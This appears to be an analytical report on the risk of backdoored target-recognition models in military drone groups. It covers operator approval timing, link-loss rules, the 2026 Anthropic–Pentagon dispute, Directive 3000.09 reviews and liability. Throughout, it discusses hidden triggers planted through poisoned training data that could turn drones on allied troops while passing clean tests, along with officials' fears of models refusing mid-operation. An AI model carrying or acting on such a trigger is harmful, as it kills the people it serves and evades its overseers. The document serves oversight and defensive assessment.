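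A map of allied positions built from radio reports is a source of information separate from the model. Suppose it misses 10% of allies and wrongly shows an ally in place of 5% of enemies, and its errors are independent of the model's. If the trigger is present and the model labels a vehicle hostile, finding no ally there on the map raises the chance that the vehicle is hostile from 52% to about 91%. That is still too low for an attack near friendly troops, but it is a large improvement from a quick check.

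Unlabelled video also helps. The recognition model labels the picture without changing it, so the operator might recognise the allied vehicle and reject the attack. But a display cropped to the model's box can hide the convoy around the vehicle, and a red "hostile" label can influence how a person reads a blurred shape. The software could show the picture first and ask the operator to identify the object before revealing the label. This takes longer, so the assessor should test the 10-second estimate for a check on the display the operator will use.

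### A hundred seconds for forty drones

In the 100 seconds a drone needs to reach the allied unit, one operator can make ten 10-second checks, enough for a quarter of the group. In general, the number of checks is

n = m × ⌊(D / v − s) / c⌋

where m is the number of operators, D the distance, v the speed, c the time for one check and s the time lost in noticing the problem and turning a drone away. The brackets mean rounding down. The table assumes that no time is lost, so s is zero.

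| Distance to the ally | Time available | Checks by 1 operator | By 2 operators | By 4 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 33 seconds | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 km | 100 seconds | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 km | 200 seconds | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 km | 400 seconds | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These figures are optimistic. If noticing the problem and turning the drones away takes 20 seconds, a single operator can check eight drones when they are 3 km from the ally, and checking all forty takes five operators. At 1 km, a single operator can check only one. Delayed video also reduces the time available for checking, since a drone moves 150 metres during a five-second delay. Extra operators allow more drones to be checked, but if all five see the same compromised label, they will all make the same mistake.

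Whether unchecked drones attack or wait matters more than the number of checks. In the worst case from earlier, a trigger sends 36 drones towards the ally. If the operator has a veto and uses it correctly ten times, the other 26 drones still attack. If each drone needs approval and the operator makes the same ten correct decisions, no drones attack. If the operator wrongly accepts half of the attacks they check, five drones attack in the first 100 seconds under approval, compared with 31 under a veto. Under approval, the remaining drones would have to circle until the operator answers.

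When the enemy is real, the time spent on approval can let attackers through. In the earlier example of 36 enemy vehicles that reach an allied position in five minutes, each attack takes 100 seconds, so it has to start within the first 200 seconds to land in time. One operator can approve only 20 attacks in that time, and the other 16 vehicles get through.

Approving targets in groups would relieve this. If the operator approves four attacks at a time in the same 10 seconds, all 36 go ahead within 90 seconds. But each attack gets only 2.5 seconds of attention, and one wrong approval releases four drones. In a triggered attack, an operator who accepts half of the groups would release about 18 drones in those 90 seconds, instead of five if each attack were approved separately. Group approval makes most sense for vehicles already identified by other means, such as an enemy column that a crewed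 aircraft has been following.

If a single command halts the whole group, the operator has to recognise only one mistake to stop the attack. Suppose the operator accepts nine in ten wrong attacks. If the ten decisions were independent, the operator would have a 65% chance of rejecting at least one. But the drones are all looking at the same allied unit, and an operator fooled by one picture may well be fooled by the next nine. In the extreme case, where the operator judges all ten the same way, the chance of stopping the attack stays at 10%.

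The operator may do better to look at the whole group. A map that plots each drone's heading from its flight controller would show 36 drones turning towards a known allied position, which is alarming whatever the labels are. If the operator spends the first 10 seconds on this map and then halts the group, the drones are still 2.7 km away. This works only if the map shows the ally and the halt command reaches the drones.

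### Whether operators would refuse

An operator who has the time and evidence to refuse an attack may still approve it. Wood and colleagues list automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily) and action bias (a preference for doing something over waiting) among the common objections to military decision-support software. They also mention framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented alters the decision. For example, an operator may respond differently to "Approve strike on hostile vehicle?" than to "What is this vehicle?" Wood and colleagues cite earlier research for these effects and don't measure them.

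The loss of the Tornado showed what can happen when a crew has learned to trust its system. But we can't work out from accidents how often operators accept bad advice, because nobody counts the times a crew doubted a wrong label and held fire.

Commanders, as well as operators, can rely too much on the system. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a podcast interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, says the real risks are less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. A commander with days to decide might see 3,000 clean trials on a readiness display and send the group close to allied troops, although those trials provide almost no evidence about whether it has a hidden trigger. The operator would then have 100 seconds to correct that decision.

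A force could test its operators for over-reliance in a simulator. Testers would plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the recognition model and mix triggered scenes into ordinary missions, without telling the operators which missions contained them. Some operators would see only the video, some would also see the model's label, and some would see the video, the label and a map of allied positions. To take invented figures, if operators recognised 95% of allied vehicles without the label but only 70% when the model labelled them hostile, the label would account for the 25-point difference. The testers should also count how often operators refuse attacks on real enemies, because an operator who refused every attack would get a perfect score on allies.

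Wrong proposals have to be rare in these trials, or the operators will start looking for them. Showing that operators accept at most 5% of wrong attacks takes about 60 wrong proposals with none accepted, by the rule of three. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, the trials need 6,000 proposals, which take nearly 17 hours to check. Twenty operators could share that work in 50 minutes each. But checking proposals for an hour in a quiet room is much easier than checking them in the sixth hour of a night under fire, so at least some sessions should include fatigue, radio traffic and a real enemy attack in progress.

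### When the link fails

If the radio link fails, the operator can no longer approve, veto or recall anything. The drone also stops receiving outside information by radio, including changes to the allied unit's position. An enemy with access to a trigger would have good reason to jam the link just before using the trigger.

The safest rule is that a drone without a link to its operator starts no new attacks. It's harder to say what the drone should do about an attack the operator has already approved. Breaking off would let an enemy defeat the group with a jammer, while continuing means relying on the on-board model to keep following the right vehicle.

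An approval that expires offers a compromise. If it lasts τ seconds, the drone can travel at most

reach = v × τ

before its weapon disarms. Suppose the approved target is 2 km from the drone and the allied unit is 3 km away. An approval that lasts 70 seconds lets the drone fly 2.1 km, enough to reach the target but not the ally, even if a trigger turns the drone round at once. The timer has to be part of the conventional arming logic, not the learned policy. If the ally is closer than the target, no time limit can protect one while allowing an attack on the other. In that case the approval should also apply only within a small area around the target, or the drone should break off.

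Once the approval has expired, the drone could circle at a safe point for a few minutes in case the link returns, then go home. It should fly home with its weapon disarmed, because the route may pass over friendly troops. In an ordinary mission, it may be acceptable to lose some drones on the way or miss some targets. A commander whose position is about to be overrun might reasonably allow longer approvals, but should decide this before launch, while there is still time to check where friendly troops are.

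Keeping the most capable models off the drone still leaves a risk from backdoors. According to Transformer, OpenAI says it supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, and argues that a weapon needs a model on board to make decisions in real time. Transformer also quotes an article in *The Atlantic* saying that Anthropic rejects this distinction because networks can connect drones on the battlefield to models in data centres. A cloud model could choose the targets while the link works and leave the final attack to a small model on board. A backdoor in either model could then cause harm, and losing the link would disconnect only the cloud model.

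### The case for and against human approval

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to A News, a Turkish news channel, it has warned that the difficulty of predicting and limiting these weapons' effects makes it harder to comply with the laws of war, especially the rules that protect civilians. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. (The state of the negotiations is a matter for the next section.)

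A backdoor supports the ICRC's concern about prediction, because the person who launches the weapon doesn't know the trigger exists. But a binding rule would help only if it required a demonstrated ability to stop an attack. If it only required someone to press "approve", an operator could comply after looking at a compromised label for ten seconds. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would also not cover drones that follow a target a person has chosen, though a trigger could redirect those too.

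Directive 3000.09 is more flexible. It allows both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by Transformer. The argument for this wording is that no single form of control suits every weapon. A gun that defends a ship against missiles in open water needs less approval for each shot than a drone searching a town, and the necessary judgement may come from the commander who switches the gun on. This flexibility is a weakness if the weapon has a backdoor, because people decide what is appropriate from what they know about the weapon, and a tampered model that passes its tests will make less supervision seem appropriate. The assessor can reduce this problem by setting the level of control as though the model might be compromised, and not relaxing it because the tests went well.

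Others argue that war moves too fast for humans to approve each action. SecurityWeek reported on a podcast in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He considers an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space against something that is attacking. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones while soldiers sleep on their base.

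Ninety seconds is enough for nine checks of 10 seconds, so time alone doesn't settle the case of a single missile. Michael argues more persuasively that the operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what the target is. If so, an approval would rest on the machine's output anyway. His examples are also fairly favourable to autonomy, since there is little friendly traffic in the path of a missile in space, and a base commander can close the airspace around the laser. A trigger that stopped either weapon from firing might do more harm there than one that made it fire, and human approval would not prevent that. The example group, however, looks for targets near allies. Speed is a weaker reason to skip approval when the drones can circle for another minute, but a strong one when an enemy column is five minutes away.

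A person can't approve individual attacks after jamming cuts the link to a drone, but can approve them beforehand. Someone who accepts that a drone must sometimes finish an attack alone can still insist that a person first choose the target, the area and the time limit.

Some also argue that machines will make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened people, so requiring approval could lead to more deaths. Wood and colleagues cite a general defence, by Fritz in 2024, of deferring to AI decision support under certain conditions. But Transformer says current drones such as the Bumblebee are less accurate than skilled humans. It adds that Waymo's driverless cars, which still drive only in carefully mapped places, mostly work because the company spent years collecting driving data and testing under human supervision. It argues that nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons.

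Suppose the machines become much better. If operators attack an ally in one engagement in 1,000 and the machines do so in one in 10,000, then over 40,000 engagements the machines would make 4 such mistakes instead of 40. One triggered attack by 36 drones would cancel that gain. The argument for relying on machines because they make fewer mistakes is therefore sound if triggered attacks are rarer than one in 40,000 engagements, and nobody knows whether they are. Even then, relying on machines doesn't require giving up all human control. A force could let them handle routine identification and still keep an operator who watches the group's movements and can halt it.

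### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a contract dispute brought disagreements about reliability and control to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024. The terms for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk.

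Both sides raised reliability but worried about different failures. In its public statement, Anthropic said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on making them more reliable. Michael feared that the model would stop working when troops needed it. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next conflict. He said the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed to find themselves so dependent on one supplier.

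Both worries are reasonable, and the same model could fail in both ways. An enemy could use a backdoor to cause either failure, and might gain as much from forty drones that refuse to fire as from forty that fire at an ally. Making a weapon stop when in doubt protects allies from a wrong attack but makes refusals more common. Adding a second supplier helps against refusals without making wrong attacks more likely, provided each supplier's model has passed its own checks.

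In a memo of 2 March, the Pentagon's Michael also warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party, which could contain hidden biases or backdoors". The California court found that the government had since backed away from the central part of this claim. The government didn't answer Anthropic's evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use. The government didn't explain in its record why such tests would miss hidden biases.

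This reasoning is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation, but a weaker one to the fear of a backdoor planted during training, which needs no later access. According to the court, the tests use prompts that imitate real applications and compare the answers with baselines. A backdoor with a rare trigger could easily pass such tests. The same is true of every other supplier's models, so this is no reason to single out Anthropic. The judge found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

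The two sides also disagreed about who should set the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought an operational role beyond its usage terms. The terms were contractual, and the company had no technical means to enforce them.

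Elected governments have a good claim to decide how a country fights, since they answer for the result and a company doesn't. There is also a good argument for listening to the people who trained the model about what it can't yet do. An assessor can accept both, because the right to use a model for any lawful purpose doesn't make the model reliable, and a supplier's doubts are evidence about reliability no matter who makes the final decision.

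In neither case would a contract stop a triggered attack once the model was in a weapon. Under its agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons and relies partly on classifiers, programs that screen how people use a model, according to Transformer. But a source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that these classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike. Evidence of human control has to come from the weapon's approval records and from trials with its operators.

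The courts have reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models could shut down and make military operations fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority did not think this law requires malicious intent, but the dissenting judge did.

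On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

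The September ruling stands unless the full court or a higher one changes it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If training a model alone makes a supplier a risk, the Pentagon would have to be equally suspicious of every company that trains a recognition model for a drone, including those that accept any lawful use.

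## Approving the system and answering for it

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, requires Pentagon officials to approve the example group before American forces can use it. The approval it needs depends mainly on who selects its targets. The directive gives an assessor good grounds for demanding evidence about tampering but leaves the reviewers to decide how much evidence is enough.

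### How the operator's job decides the review

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but an entire model of tank does not. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and end an attack. Some autonomous weapons need a senior review, in which two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The table applies these rules to four versions of the example group.

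| Version of the group | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator selects every target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator selects targets, but the drones select their own if the link fails | Autonomous | Yes |
| The drones hunt for vehicles in an area, and the operator has a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The drones defend a staffed base against a mass vehicle attack, and the operator has a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |

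The directive requires testing for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but the semi-autonomous version avoids the senior review, even though a trigger could redirect a drone after the operator has selected its target. A programme in a hurry therefore has a reason to present its drones as semi-autonomous. It can't do so if the drones have even one mode in which they are meant to select their own targets. Commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover.

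The fourth version relies on an exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. Under this exemption, the weapons may target only equipment, not people. Thirty-six enemy vehicles arriving within five minutes would probably qualify, but friendly troops are likely to be nearby in such a battle. Two smaller exemptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

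The directive's definition of a supervised weapon also requires that the operator be able to end attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the worst case described earlier, an operator with a veto stops ten attacks and 26 go ahead. A group that works this way hardly fits the definition, but it would fit much better if the operator could halt all forty drones with one command.

It is harder to tell whether the directive covers orchestration software, because it applies only to weapon systems. A program that turns a commander's words into tasks for the drones might therefore fall outside the rules that govern the drones. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would make sense for backdoors, since one wrong instruction from that software could reach the whole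 group. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the definitions but not replacing them.

### What the reviewers have to verify

The senior review takes place twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This wording suggests that a finished group of weapons bought from a company might need only the second review. The company would already have chosen the training data by then.

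Several of the requirements bear directly on a hidden trigger.

| What the directive requires | Evidence an assessor could ask for | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt | Trials in which a red team searches for planted backdoors | A real trigger unlike any that the testers planted |
| Protection against tampering | Training records that go back to the pretrained model | Poisoned data from an approved supplier |
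| Attacks that stay within the intended time and area, or stop until the operator responds | A boundary and an expiring approval, both in conventional code | An ally inside the permitted area |
| Controls that trained operators readily understand | Operator trials with some wrong labels on the screen | Mistakes that operators make only under fire |
| Monitoring of changes in data inputs and use | A log of each retraining, with test results for each version | A trigger that never appears in the monitored data |

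The directive doesn't mention backdoors or poisoned data by name. Its definition of failure comes closest, because it includes enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain". An assessor can cite this definition to ask for a search of the model for backdoors, but a programme office could argue that ordinary cybersecurity is enough.

There is no figure for acceptable risk either. Reviewers must make sure that the chance and consequences of an unintended attack fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The U.S. Department of Defense adds that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything. That is reasonable, but two groups of reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same 3,000 clean trials.

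Before the weapon is fielded, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming would help if engineers suspected a hidden trigger and had a clean model to install, but it also gives an insider a fast way to put a poisoned model on every drone.

In practice, the Pentagon may not always follow its own rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by Congress's auditors, who surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent the other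 projects. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon is fielded, so a weapon without one shouldn't pass its second review.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate testing rules. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice can come a month after the waiver, so the drones might have flown in combat before the committees could object.

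### Whether a retrained model needs a new review

The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's "system algorithms", mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Its glossary doesn't define system algorithms, so it's unclear whether they would change if a unit retrained the example group's recognition model each week on its latest recordings. They would if the term includes the model's weights, but not if it means only the model's design and training method.

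Weekly retraining would probably not require the review on either reading, because the change must also be substantial. A poisoned update could look just like a routine one, with the same design, the same mission and almost the same accuracy. Officials would have a clear reason to call the change substantial only if they already knew about the backdoor.

Still, a senior review for every version would mean 52 reviews a year, and the drones would spend much of that time flying with outdated models. That is a problem if the enemy has just introduced new camouflage and the old model can't detect targets under it.

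The directive requires testing after later changes, to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The director of operational testing, whose office lost about half its staff in 2025, decides much of what that testing involves. Testers could confirm that the boundary and the recall command still work but not search the new weights for a trigger.

A better approval would cover the retraining procedure as well as the original model. It could allow weekly updates if technicians start from the same pretrained model, record every image they add, scan each version for triggers and test it near allied decoys. Any new pretrained model, image supplier or type of target would require another review of the group by the senior reviewers. This would still miss some backdoors, but it would keep the largest changes from being treated as routine maintenance.

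Hegseth has adopted a looser rule for weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the department's announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed.

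The memo doesn't cover the example group. If the same rule did apply, officials would need evidence that a retrained model created a new risk before they could repeat the safety review. They would have trouble finding that evidence if the risk was an undiscovered trigger.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires the Pentagon to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

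No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. In April, it similarly approved new doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. Outsiders can therefore assess only the 2023 version and can't tell what, if anything, has changed.

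The administration argues that slow approval is dangerous too. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that delayed AI adoption while competitors kept developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. He also writes that AI can protect troops and make attacks precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. Announcing the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

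Some of the delay may have arisen because people misunderstood the old rules. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many people in the department believed the old version banned autonomous weapons. It didn't, so a clearer text could speed up approvals without removing any checks.

The memorandum calls for safety as well as speed. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. The definition of reliability offers little protection against a backdoor, because a system is reliable if it performs as required "under given conditions", and a tampered model can do that as long as the conditions don't include the trigger. Robustness is more useful because it also covers performance outside the intended conditions.

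Trump also wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement addresses the Pentagon's complaint in the Anthropic dispute and would also prohibit planted backdoors. The government can use a contract to punish a supplier for tampering, but not to detect the tampering. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI, which could matter more. They were due within 120 days, by 3 October, though the government has to publish them only "where appropriate".

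A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire against American and allied troops and harm to civilians in host countries. A host government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, which gives an adversary a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems".

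Gallego doesn't cite a case in which this has happened. He argues from incentives and identifies a benefit to the attacker that casualty estimates leave out. If 36 drones attacked an allied unit on its own territory, losing access to that country's airfields could hurt the United States more than losing the drones.

He asked Hegseth six questions, including how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire, and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that he had received no reply about a week after sending the letter.

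The directive's 2023 text requires designs that leave room for appropriate human judgement, and it sets out how to approve fully autonomous weapons. It doesn't require a human to be "in the loop" for every critical operational decision, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that one always is and attributed this position to the directive. The April targeting doctrine also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and raises the possibility that US forces will need completely autonomous ones.

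Some critics think even the existing directive is too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the last revision showed a serious effort to guide the development and use of these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* adds that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Without those details, it's hard to judge whether the old process was slow or strict.

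### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could put some of these rules into law, where a defense secretary couldn't change them alone. The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027, as NOTUS described it in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would make some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The Arms Control Association reported in its July issue that a Senate panel had approved the rules (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

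The bill's reporting rules would probably do more about backdoors than its vague rule on judgement. Incident reports would let Congress see whether unexplained attacks involved weapons that shared a model or a supplier.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about a new directive because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability, but he thought Congress should protect the human role in decisions to use force. His trust is reasonable for ordinary faults, since commanders want drones that hit their targets, but less reasonable for backdoors.

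Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, pointed out that lasting rules are hard to write because new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. This is a good reason to keep details such as scanning methods out of a statute, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report incidents, because that duty would apply equally well to newer drones.

The bill's final provisions on autonomous weapons were apparently unsettled in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the bill for the new command as uncertain. Vincent reported that the Pentagon planned to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by 31 December. According to the memo she obtained, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead if Congress doesn't act.

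Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then expires, and the new committees would have to start again. Their version might set stricter rules on autonomous weapons, though the president could veto it.

### Legal review, and whom it protects

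Lawyers also have to examine the weapons as a group. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. Each state carries out its own review and doesn't have to publish the result.

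The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and India are not parties. American policy still requires similar reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies them when autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are acquired or modified. A preliminary legal review comes before formal development and a full one before fielding. If the lawyers counted retraining as a modification, a retrained model might need a new legal review even if it didn't need a new senior one.

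Legal reviewers usually ask whether the weapon would be lawful in its normal, expected use. For the example group, they would want to know whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians in the places where commanders plan to use it, and how far its effects can spread. They rely on test results for much of this, so they will miss any backdoor that the testers missed. The counter-drone memo generally allows ten days for legal reviews once the necessary information arrives. That may be enough time to judge a complete file, but it leaves little time to commission a new search of the model for backdoors.

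Allied soldiers gain less from these reviews than civilians do. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. It also protects enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. But its targeting rules mostly don't regulate accidental attacks on a state's own troops or its allies' troops. An accidental drone strike on an allied tank in an empty desert might not violate any of these rules.

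The directive is broader here because its definition of an unintended engagement covers force against any people or objects the commander or operator didn't mean to target, including friendly troops. Reviewers who approve the group must therefore consider friendly fire, even though there is little international law on it. Military discipline and national courts offer some further protection. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed claims to proceed against the Ministry of Defence over a fatal attack by one British tank on another in Iraq in 2003. The claimants argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training.

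### Who answers for an enemy's trigger

If an enemy planted the backdoor, the saboteur is the most obvious person to blame but may be the hardest to punish. Soldiers are lawful targets in war, and making their own side's drones attack them is not necessarily a war crime. An employee who tampered with a model for money could still face trial under ordinary criminal law, if investigators could identify and arrest them. The law is much clearer if the saboteur meant the drones to attack civilians, because anyone who deliberately attacks civilians is responsible for it even if the weapon belongs to the other side.

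The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, not the software. This is useful because it prevents people from blaming a machine for their own careless decisions. But criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or serious carelessness, and people who reasonably trusted a tested weapon may have shown none of these. Command responsibility makes superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented. It probably wouldn't apply if a false label deceived the operator, because the operator probably wouldn't have committed a crime and a drone can't commit one.

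Blame should therefore depend more on what commanders knew than on their place in the chain of command. Suppose one commander kept the drones 1 km from the allied unit, followed the approval and had no warning. Another switched off the boundary after hearing that drones had turned towards an allied decoy in training. The same trigger could kill the same number of soldiers in both cases, but only the second commander ignored a warning. The operator, who had 10 seconds to respond and a compromised screen, would usually deserve less blame than whoever decided that one person could supervise forty drones.

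A coalition could also disagree about what counts as proper supervision. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three different policy formulations are in use among Australia's coalition partners. If an American drone killed British soldiers, investigators might have to decide whose standard applied, so partners would do better to agree on one before they fly together.

States are responsible for what their armed forces do. A government whose drones had been sabotaged might argue that the attack was beyond its control, but that argument would be weak if the government had skipped checks that could have prevented the attack. The state behind the sabotage would be responsible too, if someone could prove its role. Between NATO members, compensation may be a smaller issue than trust, because their agreement on forces stationed in each other's countries generally waives claims between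 governments for the death or injury of service members on duty. A government could still demand an explanation or withdraw its troops.

The supplier's liability depends on the contract and on national law. American service members generally can't sue their own government over injuries that arise from their service, so families may sue the supplier instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't.

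This test is hard to apply to a backdoor. The specification for a recognition model may give an accuracy figure without describing how the model should respond to every image. The company could argue that a model with 96% accuracy met the specification. The families could reply that nobody had ordered a model that attacks allies on a signal. If the company didn't know that an employee had tampered with the model, it had no known danger to report, but courts might still ask why its records and checks hadn't caught the tampering.

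The June memorandum adds a commercial penalty by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A single act of sabotage by one employee would probably not lead to this penalty. A contract for the example group could be more specific, requiring the supplier to keep the training records, report suspected tampering within a day, pay for a replacement model and accept liability if it had skipped an agreed check. The approval file should also name the officials who accepted each remaining risk, such as the risk of flying with one recognition model instead of two, so that investigators would not have to rely on the officials' memories after an attack.

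### What the Geneva talks could add

International rules might eventually require every country to carry out some of these checks. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

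In September 2026 a group of government experts completed a text on autonomous weapons for the treaty's review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that the text sets out "elements for an instrument" that could form the basis of negotiations. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on these elements without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

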